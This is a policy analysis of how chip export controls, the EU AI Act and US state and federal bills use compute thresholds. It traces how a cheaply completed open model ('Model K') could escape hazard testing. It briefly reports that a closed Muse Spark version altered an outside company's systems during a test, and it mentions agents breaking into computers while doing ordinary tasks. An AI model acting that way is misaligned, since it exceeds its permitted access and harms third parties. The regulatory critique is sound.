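In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart the Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese design firm which had ordered a matching die, and Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that government officials estimated TSMC had made more than two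 million such dies. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two of them in one package.

The United States responded with the foundry rule of January 2025, in the same week as a separate rule on exporting the weights of AI models. The foundry rule treats any logic die made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology, or anything more advanced, as a restricted AI chip for data centres unless someone shows otherwise. A foundry can therefore no longer rely only on a customer's word that a design is for something harmless.

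There are three main ways to overcome the presumption. First, the chip's designer can be a company the government has approved or authorised, such as an established American chip firm. Second, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Third, an approved packaging firm can confirm that the chip is below the same transistor limit. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, the packaging firm's limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

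The packaging firm estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit per square millimetre, then adding up all the dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die counts as 25 billion. A package with one such die is under the limit, but a package with two counts as 50 billion, so the presumption stands. The dies in a package like the 910C therefore can't be treated as two separate small chips. Leaving part of a die empty doesn't lower the count, because the calculation uses the die's full area.

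This rule combines several of the older ideas. The count is based on what the silicon could hold, just as a missile's range is calculated with full tanks, and it covers the assembled package instead of each piece. The check happens when someone can see what the die is being made into. Under an equivalent rule for AI, regulators would presume that a model published with specialised training data could exceed a hazard threshold, unless the developer or an approved tester showed that it did not.

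The presumption is broad enough to cover some laptop processors, which have more than 30 billion transistors but no role in training large models. Their makers mostly avoid it because they are approved designers, a status that is easier for a large company to get than for a new one. The rule also relies on packaging firms to report honestly, so a firm that lies could defeat it.

### Looser limits in 2026

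In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy for chips much more powerful than the H20. Exporters still need a licence, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider some exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a computing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

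Officials seem to have fitted the numbers to existing products. The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Based on the manufacturers' published speeds, the H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score, and the MI325X scores about 20,900, just below the limit.

The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. This is a simple way to stop companies from designing chips to score just under the limit. Nvidia, for example, can't introduce a chip that scores 20,999 and expect the same treatment. The exporter must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. The drawback is that the eligible chips will age, and officials will have to write another rule to allow new ones.

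Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must confirm the chips' performance, although it can test a sample. Testing a product as shipped suits chips better than open-weight models, because a customer can't usually make a chip much faster with a few hours' work. Exports of a chip to China are also limited to half the number shipped to American customers, and the recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

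A different control covers the parts of chipmaking machines. If the United States restricted only complete machines, a Chinese manufacturer could buy the important components and build its own. Since October 2022, an exporter has needed a licence for certain goods if it knows they will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. This end-use control depends on the purpose of the sale, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition. The January 2026 rule amended the same section's policy on chip licences but left this control in place. The control is weaker against buyers who use a distributor to hide their identity, because an exporter of general-purpose valves or pumps may not know where they will end up.

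### What the limits cost

Chip companies object that the controls reduce their sales and help their foreign competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2023 that broad controls imposed by one country would encourage customers to buy elsewhere. After the government restricted the H20 in 2025, Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years.

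Nvidia has an interest in this argument, and its lost market share doesn't show that the controls failed. Their purpose was to limit China's computing power, and the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy local chips anyway. But the complaint about the H20 has some merit, because Nvidia had followed a published limit and the US government then restricted the chip. If officials restrict whatever companies design to fit a limit, the limit no longer gives companies much certainty, which was the main reason to use a number.

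The complaint about overreach is also partly fair. The 2023 revision covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, because the card's computing score was above 4,800. The foundry rule requires designers of ordinary chips to prove that they aren't making AI processors. Officials accepted these burdens partly because a narrower rule would have depended on what customers said about their plans.

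Numerical limits can work even when companies design chips to meet them. A company that builds a slower chip to satisfy a limit is doing what the government wanted, provided the limit measures the right thing. The A800 was a problem because data exchange speed was a poor measure of how useful the chip would be, and the computing limit applied only to chips that also exceeded the data exchange limit.

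Unfinished AI models combine this problem with another, because users can complete them after release. Suppose a law required safeguards for any model scoring 60 or more on a hazard test. A developer could stop training at 59. Nvidia's customers couldn't easily restore the speed it had removed from the A800, but Model K's users can double the model's score for $400. The law could still set a clear numerical limit, but it would have to apply that limit to the completed model's score and state how much completion to allow for.

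## The European Union's rule for modified models

The European Union's AI Act uses a numerical threshold to decide which AI models need safety testing. The European Commission has added a second one to decide when someone who changes a model takes on a developer's duties. Both thresholds measure compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into training a model, rather than what the model can do. Completing a model like K would take only a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach either one.

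### What the Act requires of providers

The Act puts its duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. Uploading the weights to a public website counts as placing the model on the market, even if the download is free. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

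Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to companies that build on it, but the Act exempts most free and open-source models from these two duties. None of the four duties includes testing the model for hazards. Model K's summary wouldn't have to mention the dataset published alongside the model, because the developer never trained K on that dataset.

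The Act requires testing only for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. These duties apply even if the model is released as open source. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computing used to train it, but it can't avoid the classification by citing the model's safeguards.

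A compute threshold has some practical advantages over a test score. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, that a developer can estimate the amount of compute before training begins, and that outsiders such as cloud companies could help check it. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, and they cost more to train, so the rule mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

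### Which training counts

For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights. A developer can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25.

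The computing counted toward the 10^25 threshold includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments, the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, and the training of a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from.

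These last two exclusions leave out much of what makes completion cheap. The worked solutions in the s1 experiment came from a Google model that was far more expensive to train than the fine-tuning. If K's developer had used a large model to write its dataset and then published the dataset, that computing wouldn't count towards K's total, even if the developer later trained K on it. The Commission excludes this computing because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This is sensible accounting, but the count is then a poor measure of how much work went into the means of completion.

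The guidelines treat any further training by the original provider, or by someone acting on its behalf, as part of the same model, even after release. K's developer therefore couldn't publish K just below 10^25 FLOP, finish training it a month later and restart the compute count by calling the result a new model.

### One third of the original training

A downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who changes the model) becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

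Take a model with 32 billion weights, the size of the one in the s1 experiment, and suppose its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.
- One third of that: about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Fine-tuning on 25 million tokens: 6 × 32 billion × 25 million ≈ 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

The fine-tuning would have to be 240,000 times larger to reach the trigger, which means training on 6 trillion tokens. For ordinary training, the number of weights cancels out, so the rule amounts to comparing token counts.

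The same calculation can apply to Model K's completion if K is the size of this model. The figures below use the Commission's assumptions that Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed in practice.

| Modification | FLOP | Share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 25 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^18 | 0.0004 percent |
| Completing K (200 GPU-hours, $400) | 3.6 × 10^20 | 0.03 percent |
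| Costly variant of K (200,000 GPU-hours, $400,000) | 3.6 × 10^23 | 31 percent |

Even the costly variant uses less than a third of the compute needed to trigger the rule. Reaching that threshold would take about 650,000 GPU-hours, or $1.3 million at K's price of $2 an hour. The fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically used less than 1 percent of the original compute.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the trigger at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The second figure is much lower than the trigger in the example, so the compute-heavy variant of K would exceed it. The 25-million-token job would still be nearly 7,000 times too small.

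The one-third figure is only an indicator, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that other criteria could also make a change significant. Doubling K's hazard score sounds like a significant change in capabilities. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it identifies as modifications above one third. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

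Winning that argument might make little difference for K. A modifier who becomes a provider takes on testing duties only if the modified model has systemic risk, which the guidelines presume if the original did. If K is below the systemic-risk threshold, the person who completed it would only have to document the change, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data, with the usual exemption for open-source models.

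### Must the original provider foresee it?

The guidelines shift testing duties to someone who makes a large change to a systemic-risk model because, in the Commission's view, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a change will affect the risk. This suggests that the original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller changes, but the Commission doesn't say so. Orrick also finds that the guidelines don't specify who is responsible for changes below the trigger. It concludes that they imply the original provider is responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name.

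That leaves the provider responsible for modifications it may never hear about, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report back. Orrick suggests contracts that require customers to report changes and allow audits. This could work for a company that licenses a model to a few businesses, but it can't work for anonymous downloads. A licence with too many restrictions would also no longer qualify for the open-source exemptions, although the Commission accepts proportionate safety terms.

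It is also unclear whether the compute used for separate small changes is added together. Someone who trains a model three times, using 15 percent of the original compute each time, has used 45 percent in total without exceeding a third in any one round. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total.

The amount of computing seems a poor guide to what a developer can foresee. K's developer published the dataset and the script, so it could find out exactly what they do for $400. In the late variant, where a stranger publishes the dataset six months later, the computing is the same but the developer has much less reason to expect the result.

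### What the Code of Practice says about testing

Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires more than testing the model as shipped. Testers must use state-of-the-art "elicitation", technical work to bring out the full range of abilities the model can likely attain. The listed methods include fine-tuning. Testers must at least match what the relevant misusers could do.

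A misuser of K could download the dataset, so testers who ignored it would fall short of this standard. The Code therefore arguably already requires a completed-model test for a model above 10^25 FLOP, although it never mentions data supplied alongside a model. It also doesn't specify how much testers should spend. By contrast, it describes outsiders who might steal a model's weights as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of outsiders who fine-tune a model would make it harder for a developer to base its tests on a conveniently weak outsider.

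Other parts of the chapter address what happens after the test:

- Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model. Holding back the weights at first is one of the suggested measures.
- The decision to release must include a safety margin for later improvements in capability and for tests that drew out too little.
- After release, the company must monitor the model, for instance by watching software repositories and public forums, and update its report to the regulator if its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

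Samwald and colleagues include no separate measure for changes that other people make to open weights. If someone else's dataset made a model dangerous, the developer would probably have to revise its report, but the revision wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

The Code also has a shortcut that a company might exploit when releasing an unfinished model. The company can skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. Part of the evidence for this is a set of quick benchmark scores, on which K would look harmless. The company must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the two models that is likely to increase the risk materially. A dataset that doubles the hazard score should mean that neither of these conditions is met, provided that the company counts the dataset as part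 of what it is releasing.

### Models below 10^25 FLOP

The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Training the 32-billion-weight model in the example took about a third of 10^25 FLOP, and its developer could have trained it on 52 trillion tokens before reaching the 10^25 threshold. Fine-tuning it on 25 million tokens adds about one part in 700,000 to the training compute. A developer could therefore release such a model with everything needed to complete it and have no duty under these rules to test it for hazards, before or after completion.

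Even gpt-oss-120b may be below the Act's compute threshold. OpenAI reported 2.1 million GPU-hours of training, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's assumptions for the H100. The legal total could be higher, since it would include the compute used to generate any private synthetic data. But if the estimate is roughly right, the threshold would not have required the test of gpt-oss-120b, which is the best example of a completed-model test.

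The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as those models improve. This could work for a small model that is unusually capable in general, but it is harder to apply to one that is dangerous in a single field and mediocre in the rest. Completing a model with a specialised dataset would tend to produce the second kind.

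### A simple number or a test of risk

The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but uses it for practical reasons. Many companies need to know whether the rules apply to them, and the Commission thought it impossible to list every relevant capability. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure that companies can estimate fairly easily. The threshold for modifiers is a fraction of the original model's compute because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes the rule as mainly meant for the future.

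It also wanted to spare small businesses. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a spokesperson as saying that companies making only a small modification should not be "unduly burdened". This is a good reason to keep ordinary fine-tuning out of the rules. A hospital that adapts a model to summarise patient notes, for example, shouldn't need a biosecurity team. But the threshold exempts the hospital and the person completing K for the same reason, and that reason is unrelated to risk.

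Erben and colleagues think the link between training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from synthetic data and from extra computation while answering. They recommend using compute thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above the present threshold of 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would keep the list short, but outsiders could then complete more models without any duty to test them.

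Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes the main alternative, which would keep a compute threshold but combine it with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification creates a new risk or increases an existing one. The original provider would test the base model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier would test the adapted version in its intended setting. A database would record models and modifications.

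This would suit a company that adapts a model for customers, since it knows the setting and has a reputation to protect. It would do less about K, because someone completing K to misuse it won't assess the consequences for a regulator, and the original provider would test the model only as shipped, a test K passes. Hacker and Holweg argue that if the base model behaves well under standard conditions, it is reasonable to blame the modifier for later problems. That seems fair when the modifier found its own data, but much less so when the developer supplied it. They make an exception for providers who fail to warn of known limitations, and a rule on kits could build on that.

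A regulator could also measure the change directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, examines how to compare a model's capabilities or individual answers before and after modification, with compute and data as possible substitutes. Such a comparison would detect K's jump from 35 to 70 if it included the hazard test, but an average over many abilities might barely change.

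### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

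The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, seems to prefer persuasion. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. It expected these to intensify after August 2026, with formal powers available if they weren't enough. Discussions could be useful for unfinished models, because officials can ask what a company plans to publish with the weights. Such discussions are less likely to reach developers below 10^25 FLOP, who have no testing duties to discuss.

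A limited search found no revision of the one-third rule. According to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. The search found no published outcome of that review. For models like K, better criteria would probably matter more than a different compute threshold, because any threshold low enough to cover every model that someone could complete would also cover many harmless ones.

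## American definitions of a regulated model, from 2023 to 2026

American lawmakers have also relied mainly on training compute, usually with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Model K used about 3.5 percent of the American threshold, assuming the same model size as in the EU calculation. But the first federal definition also covered models that someone could easily make dangerous, which describes an unfinished model quite well. California and New York omitted this criterion from their later laws.

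### A model that "could be easily modified"

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that exhibited, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, quotes the order's examples, which include making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

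Model K fits this definition, since most people would call a $400 job easy. The definition doesn't specify who must supply the dataset, so it would also cover the late variant once the stranger had published the data. It is less clear whether the definition would cover K during the six months before that, when someone would have had to assemble the data first.

The executive order's phrase, like "readily converted" in gun law, depends on how much work is left. ATF could take its eight factors from earlier court decisions, but the executive order did not define "easily", and nobody ever applied the phrase to a disputed model. A large model trained on filtered data, as the models of O'Brien and colleagues were, would have been a hard case, because the computing costs little but the missing data may be expensive to obtain.

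Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that, until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above the higher threshold. K's developer would therefore have had nothing to report, even though K met the definition. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

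### Who answers for a derivative

California's SB 1047 came closer to making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The legislature passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The final bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. A copy with less fine-tuning than that, an unmodified copy, or a copy combined with other software would have been a "covered model derivative".

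Under SB 1047, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep both its model and the derivatives from causing or materially enabling mass casualties or similarly severe harm. The EU's one-third rule leaves unclear who is responsible for small changes, but SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible. Completing a model cheaply is a small change by this measure.

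K is much too small for the bill to cover. On the European Commission's assumptions, its training took about 1.9 million GPU-hours, or $3.9 million at $2 an hour. If a large variant of K were trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for about $225 million and published with the same kind of dataset, the completed version would be a derivative. A developer that had published the dataset could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care unless it had tested what the dataset did. If someone unconnected to the developer had published it, whether the developer had taken reasonable care would depend on what it could have foreseen. Developers of open models objected to the bill partly because they didn't want to be responsible for changes they couldn't control.

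An earlier draft could have covered some models trained with less compute, if they used enough that they "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But regulators would have judged this on common benchmarks of general performance, so K's hazard score would hardly have mattered.

In his veto message, Newsom asked whether a threshold should depend on computing and cost, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after the veto, replied that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin many start-ups. It proposed using compute to choose which models to test, and restricting models based only on the results. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats a threshold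 as a way to select models that should get further scrutiny.

This is a good argument for ordinary small models, which are very unlikely to be dangerous. It is weaker for a small model that comes with hazardous training data, because the developer knows about the data and the data is a reason to test the model. Neither Newsom's position nor the reply to it would have solved the problem of K, since K would have scored 35 in an evaluation of its "actual risks" as shipped.

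### What California and New York enacted

State lawmakers shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Illinois has since passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

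SB 53 covers broadly trained models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. As in the EU, a developer can't restart the count by releasing a model and finishing its training later. But the count doesn't include training by others, or compute used to make a dataset that the developer publishes and never uses.

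The wording is harder to apply when a second company trains someone else's model further. Suppose the first company used 9 × 10^25 operations and the second adds 2 × 10^25. The count includes the original training, so the second company's version seems to be a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26, although neither company used that much computing. By the same logic, a hobbyist who fine-tunes a frontier model for an hour has made another frontier model, which legislators probably didn't intend. The heaviest duties fall only on "large frontier developers". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws consider a company's revenue only in defining this category. California sets the threshold at $500 million a year.

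These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 53 lets developers choose which tests to include in their frameworks. The developer of the large variant of K would have to test the completed model if it had promised to do so, and could otherwise test the model as shipped. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules of this kind. Such rules make a company's promises enforceable, but a company that promises little can comply easily.

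The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models distilled from these, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The distillation clause is unusual because it depends on where a model's abilities came from. It would not have covered the model from the s1 experiment, because training it on a Google model's worked solutions cost about $28.

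The governor signed the act after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A limited search did not show whether the amendments kept the distillation clause. K is too small to fall under either state's law in any case.

### An export rule that exempted published weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department added model weights to its export controls for the first time, requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, using the same definition of "published" that applies to gun files. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. OpenAI asked a similar question about gpt-oss, which was whether it would advance the capabilities of open models.

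The developer of the large variant of K would need a licence to send the weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to post them on a public website together with the dataset. The exemption for published weights made sense for the rule's purpose of keeping valuable weights from foreign rivals, because weights that anyone can download can't be kept from them. It would make much less sense in a rule about what the public can do with a model.

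The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule.

### Which compute should count

A compute threshold can miss a capable model if developers have found ways to get more capability from less training. Pistillo and Villalobos examine several such methods. A developer can improve an existing model, build a new one partly from an old one, enlarge a model it has already trained, or let a model do more computing while it answers.

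The paper recommends counting fine-tuning towards the American threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. In the data it uses, fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant 2 percent or so once it reached 14.4 percent of the original compute. The paper also recommends that regulators allow for the compute saved by building a model from others, which can reduce the amount needed by a factor of up to about ten. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 operations could then count as if it had taken 2 × 10^26. It also recommends that regulators consider the compute a model uses while answering.

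The 15 percent threshold is stricter than the EU's one third, but completing K would still fall below it. Completing K takes about 0.01 percent of the original compute and would have to take nearly 1,500 times more to count. Even the compute-heavy variant uses only about 10 percent. If fine-tuning did count, the total would still be far below 10^26.

The evidence behind the 15 percent line is also mainly about general performance. Pistillo and Villalobos observe that fine-tuning can significantly affect narrow tasks, and show clear gains in three families of models whose fine-tuning used less than 10 percent of the original compute. Developers had fine-tuned one of these families for mathematics, and a dangerous ability can be just as narrow. Their tenfold allowance seems more useful because it starts from how capable the reused model already was. However, K would remain below 10^26 even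 if its compute were multiplied by ten.

### The wording of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with several colleagues, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. LegiScan's page on the bill listed it as still before a House committee. The bill uses the same threshold as SB 53 and counts toward it "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" by the developer.

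Several of its other definitions matter for large unfinished models. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing the weights. But the definition excludes making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". This exception is presumably meant for contractors and outside testers, but read literally, it might also cover a company that publishes an unfinished model and invites the public to develop it further. A court might well reject this reading, but a short amendment limiting the exception to private access would remove the doubt.

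The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some risks, including those from information that a model gives out if it is already publicly accessible, in a similar form, from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is normally sensible, since a model that repeats a library book adds little danger. But the developer of the large variant of K publishes the hazardous dataset itself, so anything the completed model repeats from it would already be public. Publishing the means of completion could therefore reduce the risk counted under the bill. The exclusion wouldn't cover help that goes beyond the published text, such as working out why a particular experiment failed.

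The bill's most promising provision covers a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights, enabling a new kind of fine-tuning and adding a feature. A company that first offers a model as a hosted service and later publishes the weights would therefore have to consider the risk again. Publishing a dataset for an existing model is not among the examples, but it could have the same effect on what users can do. The bill would give an official in the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for these modifications, and the official could include dataset releases.

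The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified version, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Companies with at least $1 billion in recent AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would also need a safety framework, and the very largest would need an assessment by a licensed outside organisation. As in California, each developer would set the risk thresholds in its own framework.

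The official could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, even though the bill requires the official to consider more efficient algorithms, which let developers reach a given ability with less computing. The European Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers unusually risky, but the July bill's definition of a frontier model has no such option.

Two other bills in Congress use different definitions. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would cover anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced AI system, as well as its original developer. It could therefore apply to a company that completed the large variant of K, although it would be hard to enforce against an anonymous person. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* would let a regulator set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security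 or public safety. Those thresholds could include a small model with a dangerous speciality. But the bill is about reporting incidents, which happens only after something has gone wrong.

### Three proposals in December 2026

By early December, Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

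The proposals differ most in who tests a model and what happens after testing. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally supported so far, relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, also relies on such organisations but would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

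The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The models would have to meet government standards. An earlier outline also included civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

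Hashim and colleagues don't discuss open-weight, modified or unfinished models, and it is unclear whether any of the proposals would require more than an as-shipped test. Evaluators inside a company would be best placed to run a more extensive test. They could see that staff had prepared a dataset and decided not to train on it, and could ask what the company planned to publish. An outside organisation that received only the finished weights might never learn that the dataset existed. Under MONITOR, the scope of testing would depend largely on whether a company had to apply for approval of the weights alone or of everything it meant to release with them.

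The SAFE AI draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. If the limit applied only to a company's own models, the company could stop training at the limit and publish the materials needed to train the model further. CAISI could prevent this by measuring capability growth in completed models.

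The SAFE AI draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers while doing an ordinary task. The provision probably wouldn't apply if somebody completed K to build a weapon, because that harm would be intended. SB 1047's duty of care for derivatives came closer to covering that case. Most of the SAFE AI measures would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

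### The federal review that already exists

The federal government already reviews some models before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in 2026, set up a voluntary framework that includes a classified assessment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The standards are not public, and in August five Democratic senators pressed the administration about them. The Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) called the standards opaque.

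The review has affected at least one major release. OpenAI announced that it was starting the release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to reporting quoted by the Center for American Progress. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write this practice into law. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

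MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a start-up association. The campaign argued for the value of open AI after some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks they should face the same review as closed ones. For instance, Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after an earlier, closed version had altered an outside company's systems during a test. MacCarthy sees no reason for publication to exempt the newer model from testing.

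A common objection is that reviewing open models is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that users can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. That is reasonable, but officials could address the objection more directly by also testing modified versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

MacCarthy also argues that a ban on a dangerous open model could work reasonably well, because most people get weights from large hosting sites or run them on cloud services that are subject to American law. Copies would survive elsewhere, but ordinary companies would avoid them. The same sites often host datasets, so a ban could also cover the data that completes a model. Banning the data would be most useful before many people had downloaded it, which again requires somebody to test the model and data together early.

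### The definitions side by side

| Measure | What it covers | Trigger | Later changes | Who must test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
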